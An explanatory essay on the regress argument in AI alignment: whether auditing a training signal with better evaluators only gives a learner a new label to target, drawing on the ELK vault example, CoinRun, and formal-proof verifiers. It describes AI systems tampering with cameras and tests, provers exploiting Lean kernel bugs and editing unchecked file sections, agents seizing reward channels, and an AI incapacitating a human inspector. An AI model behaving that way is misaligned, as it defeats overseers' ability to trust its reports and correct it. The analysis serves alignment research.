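# The regress argument against better checks: does separating a signal from an outcome only give the learner a new signal to target?

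## Outcomes, measurements and separating the two in training

In AI alignment, designers often cannot train a system directly on the outcome they want, so they train it on a measurement of that outcome, and the system may learn to pursue the measurement instead. A common repair is to find cases where the measurement was wrong, have someone better informed label them correctly, and train on those cases as well. Proponents of the regress argument object that the better-informed check is also a measurement, so if the system could learn to pursue the old one, it can learn to pursue the new one.

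Training on measurements is common. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, give two examples: developers check whether a function passes its test cases when they care whether it always behaves as intended, and they count the time people spend on a website when they care whether those people are satisfied. Both substitutes are reasonable, and functions that pass a decent set of tests mostly do work. But training favours anything that scores well, and a model that is rewarded for passing tests can sometimes pass them by altering them.

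### The vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, which researches the theory of alignment, illustrates the problem with a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery for stopping thieves. The owners can watch the room through a camera, but they don't know how to work all the machinery, so an AI does it for them. The AI contains a predictor, a learned model that takes the current footage and a possible sequence of actions and outputs what the camera will show afterwards. People look at such footage and judge whether the result looks good. Another model learns to predict their judgements, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted footage people would judge to be good.

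A person can follow some action sequences from start to finish, but many are too complicated. One of those might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after the real one is gone. Either way, the diamond looks safe on the screen. The people who supplied the verdicts judged by the screen, so the AI has no incentive to avoid such plans, and it has some incentive to prefer them if they are easier to carry out than guarding the diamond.

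The outcome (O) is the state of the world the designers want, which in this example is the diamond being in the vault. A measurement is any process that reports on the outcome and can be wrong. The camera is a measurement, but it can be grouped with the person at the screen as the first measurement (M1), since footage is no use until somebody looks at it. The label (L) is the value that goes into the training data, either "success" or "failure". The evaluator is the person, program or procedure whose verdict becomes the label. For now, the evaluator is the person at the screen, so L repeats M1.

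Tampering means making a measurement show success without bringing about the outcome. Using a fake diamond and doctoring the camera both count, although only doctoring the camera involves touching any equipment. The Alignment Research Center's later note, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, makes the same distinction between the diamond remaining in the vault and only appearing to remain there, whether because of the cameras or a substitute.

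Suppose training leaves the AI with something worth calling a goal. An outcome goal refers to the outcome itself, such as keeping the diamond in the vault. A label goal refers to whatever the top evaluator would record, which at this stage means making the camera show a diamond. *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, draws a closely related distinction using a strawberry in front of a webcam. The teacher wants the learner to understand that a strawberry is what causes these pixels. A learner that instead concludes that this arrangement of pixels is a strawberry could satisfy its goal by holding a picture of a strawberry up to the lens.

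### Why agreeing signals leave the goal open

Here is a small training set for the vault, with every case taken from ordinary operation.

| What happens | Diamond in vault (O) | Camera shows a diamond (M1) | Label (L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody comes near the vault | yes | yes | success |
| The AI locks the door before a thief reaches it | yes | yes | success |
| A thief walks in and carries off the diamond | no | no | failure |
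| A thief comes through the roof while the AI is busy with the door, and takes the diamond | no | no | failure |

The column for the diamond and the column for the camera are identical. A system that sorts these four cases by the diamond would match every label, and so would one that sorts them by the camera. Training changes a model where its output differs from a label, so it would leave both systems as they are. Another million cases of the same sort would not help, because the two columns would still match.

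Christiano and colleagues make this point about a slightly different pair of models, which answer questions about the vault. One reports what the AI's own picture of the world implies, and the other reports what a human would conclude from the video. If the human makes no mistakes in the training cases, the two have the same loss (the number that training tries to bring down), and it isn't obvious which of them training would find. That has to depend on something other than the data, usually called inductive bias, which is whatever makes a training process prefer one solution over another that fits the data equally well. Inductive bias might favour the diamond, but nothing in the table shows that it does.

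Researchers have observed this in CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In the ordinary training levels, the coin is always at the far right. *CoinRun* (2023) calls "get the coin" and "go to the right" equivalent reward functions on those levels, meaning that they reward the same behaviour. In experiments reported in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin. They looked for agents that played well but missed the coin and ran on to the end of the level. They counted agents that died or got stuck separately, because those had merely played badly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents that met a coin in the middle of the level typically ignored it.

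This problem has occurred in practice, at least for small agents in small games. The designers rewarded the agents only for getting the coin, but the agents still learned a goal of reaching the right-hand wall.

### Adding audited cases

The natural response is to decorrelate the two columns, which means adding training cases in which the measurement and the outcome disagree, so that a learner can tell them apart. In the vault, this requires a way to check on the diamond without relying on the camera. Suppose the owners hire an inspector who walks into the vault, picks up the stone and writes down what he finds. His report is a second measurement, M2. In each case he audits, his verdict becomes the label, because he is better informed than the person at the screen. The owners now have a stack of measurements, an ordered set of checks in which each corrects the errors of the one below.

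| What happens | Diamond in vault (O) | Camera shows a diamond (M1) | Inspector records a diamond (M2) | Label (L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief leaves a glass copy and takes the diamond | no | yes | no | failure |
| A thief tapes a photograph over the lens and takes the diamond | no | yes | no | failure |
| Dust covers the lens and the diamond stays where it is | yes | no | yes | success |

If the goal is "make the camera show a diamond", the glass copy and the photograph count as successes and the dusty lens counts as a failure. All three judgements are wrong, while "keep the diamond in the vault" gives the right one in each case. A system with the camera goal would make errors on these cases, and training would push it towards something else.

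The goal "make the inspector record a diamond" also fits all seven cases. The inspector made no mistakes in the audits, so his column matches the diamond's, just as the camera's column did in the first table. Nobody audited the earlier cases, but an inspector who had gone in would have agreed with the camera every time, so those cases don't rule out the inspector goal either. The label goal now refers to the inspector instead of the camera, and it fits the data as well as it did before.

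Other wrong goals also fit the labels. "Keep thieves out of the building" agrees with all seven, since the diamond goes missing in exactly the cases where a thief gets in. The designers can easily rule out this goal by adding a case in which a thief gets in but leaves empty-handed. The inspector confirms that the diamond is still there, so the label is "success", even though the goal was not met.

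To rule out the inspector goal, a similar case would have to be one in which the diamond is gone, the inspector records a diamond, and the label is "failure". The first two conditions are easy to imagine. The copy might fool the inspector, or he might never reach the vault. Christiano and colleagues treat a human who visits in person as one more sensor, and they are most concerned that the AI, probably along with other AI systems, might incapacitate the visitor and write the report itself. But the label comes from the inspector's report, which records a diamond, so the case would enter the training set as a success. That is worse than leaving it out, because a system that cared about the diamond would then be marked wrong.

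### What the remedy achieves

Audits are still useful. They rule out the camera goal, which was probably the most likely way for this vault to fail. They also make cheating harder, since a plan that used to need only a photograph now has to get past a man with a magnifying glass. Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to set up many independent sensors, including cameras that watch one another so that nobody could easily tamper with all of them at once. They don't rely on this approach for two reasons. It may fail against a sufficiently sophisticated system, and at best we would find out whether it does by experience. They also think it is an unstable position to have to keep installing sensors to protect the diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it.

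CoinRun shows the remedy at its best. When *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* placed the coin at random in more of the training levels, fewer agents ran past it. The replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* needed surprisingly little variety: agents trained with coins only in the rightmost 20% of the level found coins anywhere in it. A modest number of disagreements can apparently be enough to move a learner off a bad goal, even in parts of the level where it never saw a coin. A designer who has read these results might understandably use the same remedy again.

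But CoinRun has an advantage over the vault because the same program places the coin and gives the reward. No plausible sequence of jumps would earn the agent a reward for a coin it never touched. The label and the outcome are for practical purposes the same thing, and the only measurement that needed separating from the outcome was an accidental one, the position of the wall. Christiano and colleagues remark that designers would be in better shape with "a ground truth label instead of just the human's judgment", which CoinRun's designers had.

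Roger and colleagues built a version of the vault without that advantage. It consists of short computer programs in which a "vault" is a list that starts out containing a "diamond", and a protector and a robber each take a few actions on it. Each program then measures how shiny the shiniest object in the vault is, how hard the hardest one is, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the vault's contents are printed. In one example, the robber removes the diamond, a rock of the same hardness stays behind, and the protector has rewritten the functions that report the shine and print the contents. All three measurements come back positive even though the diamond is gone.

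The researchers call such a case a fake positive. It passes every available check even though the true outcome is negative, so the vault's owners could not label it correctly. Of the 20,000 harder programs in the training data, 10% are fake positives and 40% are real ones, so one in five of the programs that pass every check has lost its diamond. The researchers chose these proportions, which therefore don't show how often real systems would do this. They know which positives are fake because they wrote the programs. They keep that knowledge out of the training data because the harder programs stand in for situations that the people in charge don't understand, where nobody could give a true label.

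### One step on

The owners can hire a second inspector to audit the first. She catches the copy that fooled him, and her verdict becomes the label. The goal "make the first inspector record a diamond" then no longer fits the labels, as happened with the camera goal, but "make the second inspector record a diamond" fits all of them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2016 wiki article *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* had already described this step. One person puts objects in front of an AI's webcam, and another, User2, presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry. The label comes at the end of a chain of causes: the strawberry sits on a pedestal, User2 sees it, she classifies it, and she presses the button. The designers want to point the AI at the strawberry, but they can only do so through the end of this chain. A plastic strawberry that fools User2 would also get the button pressed, and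 so would a small robot that runs over and presses it. Yudkowsky then considers adding a User3 who watches and overrides the wrong labels. He replies, in a parenthesis, that we can imagine the AI modelling User3 and manipulating or bypassing him as well, "etcetera".

The "etcetera" makes this a regress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* defines an infinite regress as a series with a first member and no last one, in which each member in some sense generates the next. Such a series can be harmless. Every natural number has a successor, which has a successor in turn, and hardly anyone considers this a flaw in arithmetic. Philosophers object when each step was supposed to remove a difficulty and instead recreates it. The encyclopedia quotes J. M. E. McTaggart, who raised this objection in 1908 to a defence of the ordinary view of time. He wrote that in removing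 the contradiction, "you produce it over again in the explanation". A separate paper with the same title, *Infinite Regress Arguments* (2013), distinguishes two uses of such arguments. They can refute a universal claim, or they can show that a proposed solution never solves the problem it was meant for. An argument against better checks has to be of the second kind.

In the vault example, the training cases fitted both a goal about the diamond and a goal about a measurement. A better measurement was meant to solve this, but the cases then fitted both a goal about the diamond and a goal about the better measurement. How much this matters depends partly on what the owners wanted. If they only wanted a vault that is hard to rob without anyone noticing, each inspector may well be worth hiring. If they wanted a system that aims at the diamond, it is much less clear what the second inspector added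 that the first had not, or whether any number of further inspectors would make the diamond the system's goal.

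## The regress argument, premise by premise

The claim that no number of inspectors would make the diamond the system's goal depends on four premises:

1. Every label comes from some measurement.
2. The label goal fits the training data at least as well as the outcome goal does.
3. Outside training, the system can reach cases in which the top measurement and the outcome differ.
4. Training may select the label goal. In a bolder version, training will select it.

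People draw two different conclusions from this. The weak conclusion is that data alone do not exclude the label goal, which follows from premises 1 and 2. Premise 3 explains why this matters, since a system that only wanted a good report would still guard the diamond well if it could never get the report without the diamond being there. The strong conclusion is that training will produce a system with the label goal, which requires the bolder version of premise 4. Someone can accept the weak conclusion and still think training will very probably produce a system that wants to protect the diamond, just as hardly anyone worries that the world began last Thursday, complete with our memories, even though those memories can't rule it out.

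### Proofs and simulators

Premise 1 is hard to deny for vaults, where somebody always has to look. It seems weakest in mathematics and simulations, where a computer can apparently check the truth directly.

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. A program called the kernel checks every step, and developers train AI provers by rewarding them for proofs that pass. If the designers want only a valid proof of a particular formal statement, a correct kernel checks for exactly what they want, because a valid proof is one that follows the rules. Unlike the inspector's report about the diamond, the label then can't be wrong about a hidden fact.

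Usually, though, designers want a proof of a particular theorem, and somebody has to translate that theorem into Lean first. The kernel does not check the translation, as Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman point out in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026). They audited five widely used collections of test problems and modified copies of them, about 10,000 problems in total. Their automatic checkers produced 4,833 findings, of which 398 came with a machine-checked certificate that something was wrong, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem. These counts are not error rates, because the copies overlap. One translation left out the condition that a space is finite-dimensional. Another contained contradictory assumptions, from which anything follows, so a prover could complete the proof without doing any of the intended mathematics.

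The kernel can also be wrong about the formal statement itself. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a proof that exploited a bug and appeared to disprove the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers. He had produced it with AI assistance, according to the postmortem that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The kernel accepted the proof, and so did Nanoda, a separately written checker, as Brossard reports in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (2026). Kiran Gopinathan identified the bug three days later, and the developers pushed a fix within about an hour of his report.

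Nanoda is a second measurement in a stack, and as in the vault example, it could be fooled too. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), Nanoda did not share the kernel's bug. But it had an unrelated one, and Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both. In another set of notes, six days before that release, Lean (2026) announced a fix for a different kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, expects more of this. Brossard quotes him as saying that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

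Provers have also learned such tricks in training. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe at least three proofs claimed for the prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that passed only because of a bug in older versions of Lean. They conclude that provers trained by reinforcement learning "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward", but three proofs are weak evidence for such a general claim. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) gives a fuller account of another prover. The original checks covered the syntax and the statement of the target theorem, but the prover could still edit the rest of the file, and it learned to cheat there. After the developers wrote a stricter check and resumed training from the 80th step, the cheating largely went away.

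Premise 1 therefore applies much less to formal proof than to the vault. The kernel is a finite program with a fixed job and could in principle have no bugs, so this series of checks could end. But the kernel only checks whether the proof establishes the formal statement. A person still has to judge whether that statement is the one the mathematicians meant, and can be wrong.

A simulator can similarly look up any fact about the world it creates, which is why CoinRun's designers had such good labels. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) object in *REALab* that most simulators also deliver the reward to the agent in a way it cannot alter. Real feedback passes through people and machinery that an agent can influence. They therefore built a simulated room in which the agent has to read its reward from the distance between two blocks. A separate program sets the distance, but the agent can push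 the blocks, which corrupts the reward temporarily or permanently depending on which block it moves.

The agent in that room can receive a false reward value even if the reward's definition is perfectly accurate. Kumar and colleagues compute a separate true score from the simulation's underlying state and use it only to judge the agent. They note that such a score is efficiently computable "possibly only in simulation".

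Labels can thus match the outcome when the designer cares only about the simulated world, but a designer who wants a robot to run across a real floor is using the simulation to measure how it would do there, and that measurement can fail. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions a simulated cheetah that learned a cartwheeling gait and beat earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator. The program could no doubt still read the cheetah's position from memory, but by then the position was poor evidence about running.

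### Why the label goal fits at least as well

In his strawberry example, Yudkowsky argues that concepts closer to the button should be better than "strawberry" at predicting when User2 presses it, if the AI is smart enough to understand them. Suppose User2 slips on a banana peel and hits the button while there is a scarf on the pedestal. The concept "strawberry" can't explain that label, but a learner that also models the control room can, because positive labels are more likely when there is a peel on the floor. This learner loses no accuracy on ordinary strawberries, because its model also covers User2 pressing the button for them.

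In *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), Abram Demski makes a related point about a system that learns from labelled examples what counts as building a bridge. If the system judges by its camera, it can meet its goal by playing a video of a bridge going up. Designers can label tricks like this as failures, but they can't list all of them in advance. So Demski supposes that the system first learns a model of the physical world, then learns from the examples which states of that model count as building a bridge. Such a system might well reject a new, unlabelled trick for the right reason, which is that no bridge gets built.

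One wrong hypothesis still survives. The system could take "building a bridge" to mean being in a situation that people recorded as a training example and labelled a success. This matches every label because it describes the labels. To train it away, the designers would need an example that fits this description but that people had labelled a failure, which is impossible because an example fits the description only if people labelled it a success.

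The inspector goal survived in the vault for the same reason, though this is guaranteed only if the inspector checked every case. If the camera supplied some labels that the inspector would have disagreed with, the goal that fits is "whatever the process that supplies the labels would record".

### How much better the fit can be

Demski claims only that the wrong hypothesis is at least as accurate as the right one, while Yudkowsky says that the best predictor of the labels will always be whatever makes somebody press the button. A short derivation shows when the label goal predicts the labels only as well as the intended goal and when it predicts them better.

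Let X be everything about a case that a learner could use, including the state of the control-room floor, and suppose that X determines whether the outcome occurred, so that O is a function of X. Consider two predictors of the label, one given only O and one given X. The second can use X in any way, including to model the evaluator. Each predictor assigns a probability to every possible label. Its penalty is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it assigned to the actual label. The penalty is 0 bits if p is 1, and 1 bit if p is 1/2.

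The best predictor that knows only O pays H(L|O) per case on average, which is the uncertainty about the label that remains for someone who knows the outcome. The best predictor that knows X pays H(L|X). Since X determines O, someone who knows X learns nothing more from being told O as well, so H(L|X) equals H(L|O,X). The difference between the two penalties is then

H(L|O) − H(L|X) = H(L|O) − H(L|O,X) = I(L;X|O).

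The last term is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much someone who already knows the outcome can learn about the label from the rest of the case. It is never negative, so Premise 2 is mathematically true as long as the label goal can depend on the whole case.

The difference is zero if the evaluator makes no mistakes or only random ones. If a finger twitch makes User2 mislabel one case in a hundred, and nothing in X predicts the twitch, neither predictor can do better than to give the correct label a probability of 99%. (A learner might memorise the random mistakes in its training set, but that would not help it predict new labels.) The label goal has an advantage only if some mistakes can be predicted from the case.

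Suppose 1% of the labels in 10,000 cases are wrong, errors are equally frequent among strawberries and everything else, and X predicts every error. The predictor given X has zero log loss. The predictor given only O minimizes its loss by assigning 99% probability to the correct label. Its loss is about 0.0145 bits in the 99% of cases where the label is correct and about 6.64 bits in the rest. The average is 0.081 bits per case, or 808 bits in total.

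| Labels that are wrong | What predicts the errors | Advantage per case (bits) | Over 10,000 cases (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | nothing | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | there is a peel on the floor in 2% of cases, and half of those labels are wrong | 0.061 | 608 |
| 1% | X predicts every error | 0.081 | 808 |
| 0.1% | X predicts every error | 0.011 | 114 |

For a learner that weighs hypotheses by Bayes' rule, 808 bits, about as much information as 101 characters of plain text, multiplies the odds in favour of the label goal by 2⁸⁰⁸. The outcome goal could still be more probable if the learner started with an even stronger preference for it, perhaps because a strawberry is much simpler to describe than User2 and her mistakes. What training prefers apart from fit is a separate question.

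The pattern of the errors matters more than their number. An evaluator who is wrong 5% of the time at random gives the label goal no advantage, while one who is wrong 0.1% of the time in a predictable way gives it 114 bits. Collecting more cases of the same kind doesn't help, because this advantage grows with the number of cases, reaching about 1,141 bits at 100,000. A better evaluator does help, because she makes fewer mistakes for the label goal to explain, but at best the outcome goal fits her labels only as well as "what she would record" does.

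Yudkowsky's "always" is therefore a little too strong, because the labels favour the button over the strawberry only if the mistakes have a pattern that the learner can detect. He allows that the learner may not be able to detect it at first. An AI might understand strawberries during development and User2's psychology only later, so the button's advantage could appear after the designers had finished checking for it.

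He also explains why the AI couldn't run an experiment to find out which concept the designers meant. The obvious test is to press the button when User2 doesn't think there is a strawberry on the pedestal. The system would then receive a positive label, which would favour the button hypothesis. But the experiment interferes with the only channel User2 could have used to say that this was not what she wanted.

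### A gap for every stack, or one gap for all of them

The claim that better measurements leave a gap can mean two things. It can mean that every finite stack of measurements leaves some gap, though not the same one each time, as when each new inspector removed one goal and left another. Or it can mean that a single gap survives every stack. The surviving goal would be something like "make whatever ends up as the label read 'success'", which fits however many inspectors the owners hire. The first claim doesn't imply the second, just as everybody having a mother doesn't mean that one person is everybody's mother.

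Yudkowsky's aside about adding a User3 describes a new gap at each step, while his phrase about whatever gets the button pressed and Demski's hypothesis about what people labelled as successes each describe a single gap. The double-label argument works only for goals like the last two. It cannot protect a goal about the first inspector, because the second inspector can label as a failure something the first labelled a success.

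Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, formalize the claim that every stack leaves a gap. They assume that the quality of a piece of work has N separate dimensions and that any evaluation covers only K of them, with K smaller than N. They then prove that an agent which responds to the evaluation puts too little effort into the dimensions it leaves out. But they take the gap itself as an axiom, and they write that no alignment researcher should find it deniable. It seems deniable to me at least when N is modest and the designers have the resources to measure every dimension.

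They in effect answer this with a further axiom that, for AI agents that use tools, pairs of interacting tools add quality dimensions. Ten tools make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the square of the number of tools, the share of quality that it covers falls towards zero.

If each new inspector of the vault leaves a new gap, the gaps might still get smaller until the AI can't exploit any of them. Better inspectors wouldn't shrink the problem in this way if the AI's goal is about whatever ends up as the label, because that goal isn't tied to any particular inspector. But a system could have a goal about the man with the magnifying glass without any idea that it is in training, whereas a goal about labels as such requires some concept of the training process, which the agents in CoinRun presumably lacked.

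### Cases the system can reach

Premise 3 requires the top measurement and the outcome to differ somewhere the system can reach. The most general result in its favour comes from Skalse and colleagues, who asked when it is safe to optimise a substitute for the true reward. They compare policies, which are complete rules for how an agent acts. They call a substitute hackable if one policy scores higher than another on the substitute but lower on the true reward.

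In their example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A substitute reward that counts only the attic ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, while the owner ranks them the other way. A substitute that counts the attic and the bedroom never reverses the owner's ranking of any two of the eight possible choices of rooms, so it is safe to optimise even though it leaves out the kitchen.

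That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. A robot that tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic averages 0.5 on the substitute, and one that always cleans the kitchen gets 0, but the owner values them at 0.5 and 1. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the agent may use any random policy, and neither reward gives every policy the same value, a substitute is unhackable only if it ranks every pair of policies exactly as the true reward does. This holds even when considering only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the substitute.

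For a finite set of policies, they show that there is always a substitute that is unhackable but neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by adding a condition. If each policy is plotted as a point based on how often it takes each action in each state, the points must not all lie on a single line.

A digital computer can store only finitely many policies, so the more hopeful result is arguably the one that applies to real systems. But it guarantees only that a safe substitute exists, which gives the owners no reason to think that the inspector's report is one. The impossibility result is also limited, because it shows only that an imperfect measurement ranks some pair of policies wrongly. It leaves open whether training would ever move a system from the better policy to the worse one. Skalse and colleagues call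 their definition conservative for this sort of reason.

In the vault example, whether premise 3 holds depends largely on the AI's abilities. An AI that can only lock doors may have no way to fool the inspector. If so, the premise is false for that AI, whatever the theorem implies about policies it could never carry out. The premise becomes more plausible as the AI gets better at making glass copies. How much harm the remaining gaps would do is a separate question.

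### From "may" to "will"

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, start from the weak conclusion. They find that an idealised agent that learns about its goal from what it observes can never tell a message from what it refers to. If its designers send a large reward because something in the world pleases them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what pleased them, and "no observation can refute that". They then argue that this conclusion gives the agent an incentive to take control of its reward.

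An agent whose observations leave two hypotheses open may act on the worse one, but it does not have to. It might consider the worse hypothesis very unlikely, or find that guarding the diamond does well enough under both. In a popular account for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter nevertheless say that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. That conclusion requires assumptions about how such an agent weighs the two hypotheses and what it can do about them, and those assumptions do not follow from its inability to refute one of the hypotheses.

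Yudkowsky is more pessimistic than most about alignment. His list of reasons to expect disaster, MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), includes the problem of getting a system to aim at particular things in its environment. But he writes there that he does not claim any of the listed problems is impossible to solve in principle. He argues that nobody is on course to solve them in time, on the first try that matters.

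Wang and Huang describe their result as an inevitability, and their model shows where it relies on the bolder version of premise 4. A number λ, between 0 and 1, represents how far the evaluation, rather than what the designers want, drives the agent's behaviour. If the designers value a dimension of quality at w and the evaluation leaves it out, the agent values it at only (1 − λ)w. The proof requires λ to be greater than zero. If λ were zero, the agent would value every dimension as the designers do, and there would be no distortion even though the evaluation still had all its gaps.

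## Three better labellers and the goals that survive them

The owners of the vault could ask the AI whether the diamond is still there instead of hiring another inspector. If the camera will show a diamond only because a thief has taped a photograph over the lens, it's hard to see how the AI could predict that footage unless its calculations represented the photograph. The AI would then already contain the information that the owners lack. Christiano and colleagues call the problem of extracting this information "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK. Much of their 2021 report tries to solve the problem with better and better labels, and the report is probably the most detailed version of the regress argument.

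They add a second output, called the reporter, to the predictor. It reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" With an honest reporter, the owners could reject any plan for which the answer was no, even without knowing how the trick worked. But the labels used to train the reporter are people's answers to the same questions.

### Two ways of answering

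To make the argument concrete, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows, with probabilities for the values of each variable given the variables that point to it. Inference means observing a few of the variables, such as the footage, and working out how likely the others are to take each value. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person's net might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack".

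They want the reporter to be a direct translator, which looks through the predictor's points for the diamond and sets the person's variable to match, so that people get the answer they should believe. They fear it will be a human simulator, which takes only the actions and the predicted footage from the predictor and works out what a person who saw them would conclude. It therefore gives people the answer they would have believed anyway. The direct translator corresponds to the outcome goal and the human simulator to the label goal, although a reporter only answers questions and need not want anything.

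People label only cases they are sure about, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. Both reporters then fit every label. Predictable mistakes in the labels would favour the human simulator, just as the banana peel favoured the label goal. Christiano and colleagues worry more about the tie that remains when the labels are perfect. They mostly set the problem of mistakes aside because they see several ways to reduce it. For example, if 10,000 cases were enough to train the direct translator, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would be tolerable. Training could also penalise an answer only when a person is confident that a different one is better, and AI critics could point out where that person might be wrong.

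### The builder and the breaker

They test each idea on paper, in a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a method for training the reporter. The breaker describes a possible world in which the method might fail, including how the predictor works there, and the builder describes what a good reporter would do in that world. The breaker then describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead. The builder can demand more detail and try to show that the breaker's story is inconsistent. If the story remains consistent, the builder needs a new idea.

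The breaker doesn't have to show that the story is likely, but the failure in it must be clear. The bad reporter must give a plainly wrong answer to a straightforward question that the AI understands and has the information to answer correctly. Borderline cases about what counts as a diamond don't qualify.

Labels from a person who only watches the footage rule out a reporter that answers yes to everything, since some of the tampering is obvious, but they don't rule out the human simulator.

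### Labels from the person at the controls

The builder next proposes that a trusted person operate the vault by hand, try to fool the people watching, and supply the labels herself. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could find. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nobody has touched the camera. The operator's label is correct because she knows what she did. A reporter that simulates the observer gets this case wrong, so training on the operator's labels penalizes it.

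The labels don't penalize a reporter that systematically checks for all hundred flaws. This reporter still relies entirely on human concepts, but it uses them more thoroughly than any observer would. No reporter can do this inference perfectly, because an operator could encrypt a message that no observer could decipher in any reasonable time, so Christiano and colleagues imagine one that does the best inference it can. If the predictor foresaw the doctored footage, it must have spotted the flaw, and they argue that the reporter could then spot it too. If the predictor missed the flaw, the direct translator would also give the wrong answer. Either way, the labels give the direct translator no advantage.

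The two reporters would disagree if the AI later exploited something that human concepts don't cover. For example, it might know a fact about transistors that lets it corrupt the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless to people. The direct translator would report the tampering and its rival would not. So the surviving reporter doesn't have to copy the person who supplied the labels, and it can be better than she is at finding flaws while still missing this tampering.

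### Labels from faster science

Human concepts were the limit, so the builder tries to extend them. AI assistants help people make observations, form hypotheses and run experiments much faster. The operator then uses what people learn to plan attacks she couldn't have thought of before, perhaps including the transistor trick, and labels the results. Christiano and colleagues assume, in the builder's favour, that methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, make the assistants honest and useful, although nobody knows whether this is true.

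These labels exclude the reporter that was limited to the old human concepts. The remaining reporter does its best inference with the best concepts that people can understand and have the resources to discover. It could still fall short of the predictor, because gradient descent, the repeated small adjustments by which neural networks learn, might find useful patterns with fewer resources than science needs. Christiano and colleagues compare a more powerful version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could explain why a particular protein folds the way it does. They think the explaining model might well take far more resources to train.

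This counterexample depends on a limited budget. The builder has agreed to find a method that costs only a little more than training the same AI without it, since developers might otherwise prefer the cheaper and more dangerous system. With unlimited money and time, people could keep doing science until they caught up with the predictor, and the breaker would need a different counterexample.

Here is how the reporters would do on four ways of hiding a theft:

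| What hides the theft | Simulates the viewer | Best inference, existing concepts | Best inference, concepts from affordable science | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hand visibly covering the lens | reports it | reports it | reports it | reports it |
| Software flaw number 9 | misses it | reports it | reports it | reports it |
| A transistor effect that assisted science can find | misses it | misses it | reports it | reports it |
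| An effect that only the predictor's training found | misses it | misses it | misses it | reports it |

Each better labeller has made one more row available for training. To label the bottom row, people would need to understand an effect that they could not discover through any science within their budget.

### Labels from people who adopt the best model

The builder's last attempt is to use gradient descent to make discoveries and then give people the results. Imitative generalization, a speculative method, searches for the changes to a person's Bayes net that would let her predict the footage best, with a penalty for changes she finds improbable. She then uses the improved net to operate the vault and answer questions about it. If this works, she can label cases in the bottom row, and her labels rule out the reporter that was limited to the science people could feasibly do.

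But the best net might contain no variable for diamonds, or it might keep the variable but change what it means, which could be worse if nobody noticed. The person would then predict the footage extremely well but not know how to label a question about the diamond. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch, meaning that the concepts in the learner's model of the world differ from those in the evaluator's.

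They give a small example using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules based on how many of their neighbours are alive. The imaginary people in this world can't see single cells, only how many are alive in each large block of the grid, and they explain these totals in terms of objects. One kind of object, called D, has size 5 and moves diagonally. The predictor tracks individual cells. Every D is a particular pattern of cells, so a correct translation exists, but Ds don't appear in the rules for cells. Someone who adopted the predictor's model would have to find the pattern before she could use the model to label a question about Ds.

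Christiano and colleagues think such a neat mismatch, with one complete physics underneath another, is unlikely in practice. They worry more about a model whose useful patterns don't match anything people have words for. Researchers who look inside large language models find some structures they recognise, but much of what they find is unfamiliar.

### Where the climb stops

Unlike the vault's inspectors, who could have been added without end, this series of labellers stops. Each counterexample relied on something that the predictor had learned and the labeller had not. If people knew everything relevant that the predictor knew and still had the concept of a diamond, a reporter that simulated them thoroughly would be right whenever the direct translator was. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) considers a human simulator that imitates the limit of a process in which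 AI helps people train another AI, which helps people train another, and so on. It concedes that such a simulator might be too slow or complex for training to favour, or might answer every question correctly.

The hopeful ending requires people to catch up with the predictor and still be able to talk about diamonds when they do. It also requires the reporter to imitate an evaluator who is free to answer. Christiano and colleagues mention a worse possibility in a footnote. If a label depends on an attack that no human operator could plausibly have planned, the best explanation might be that a more intelligent AI has killed the operator and taken over her job. A reporter that predicted what would be recorded in that case would be no help, however much the operator had known.

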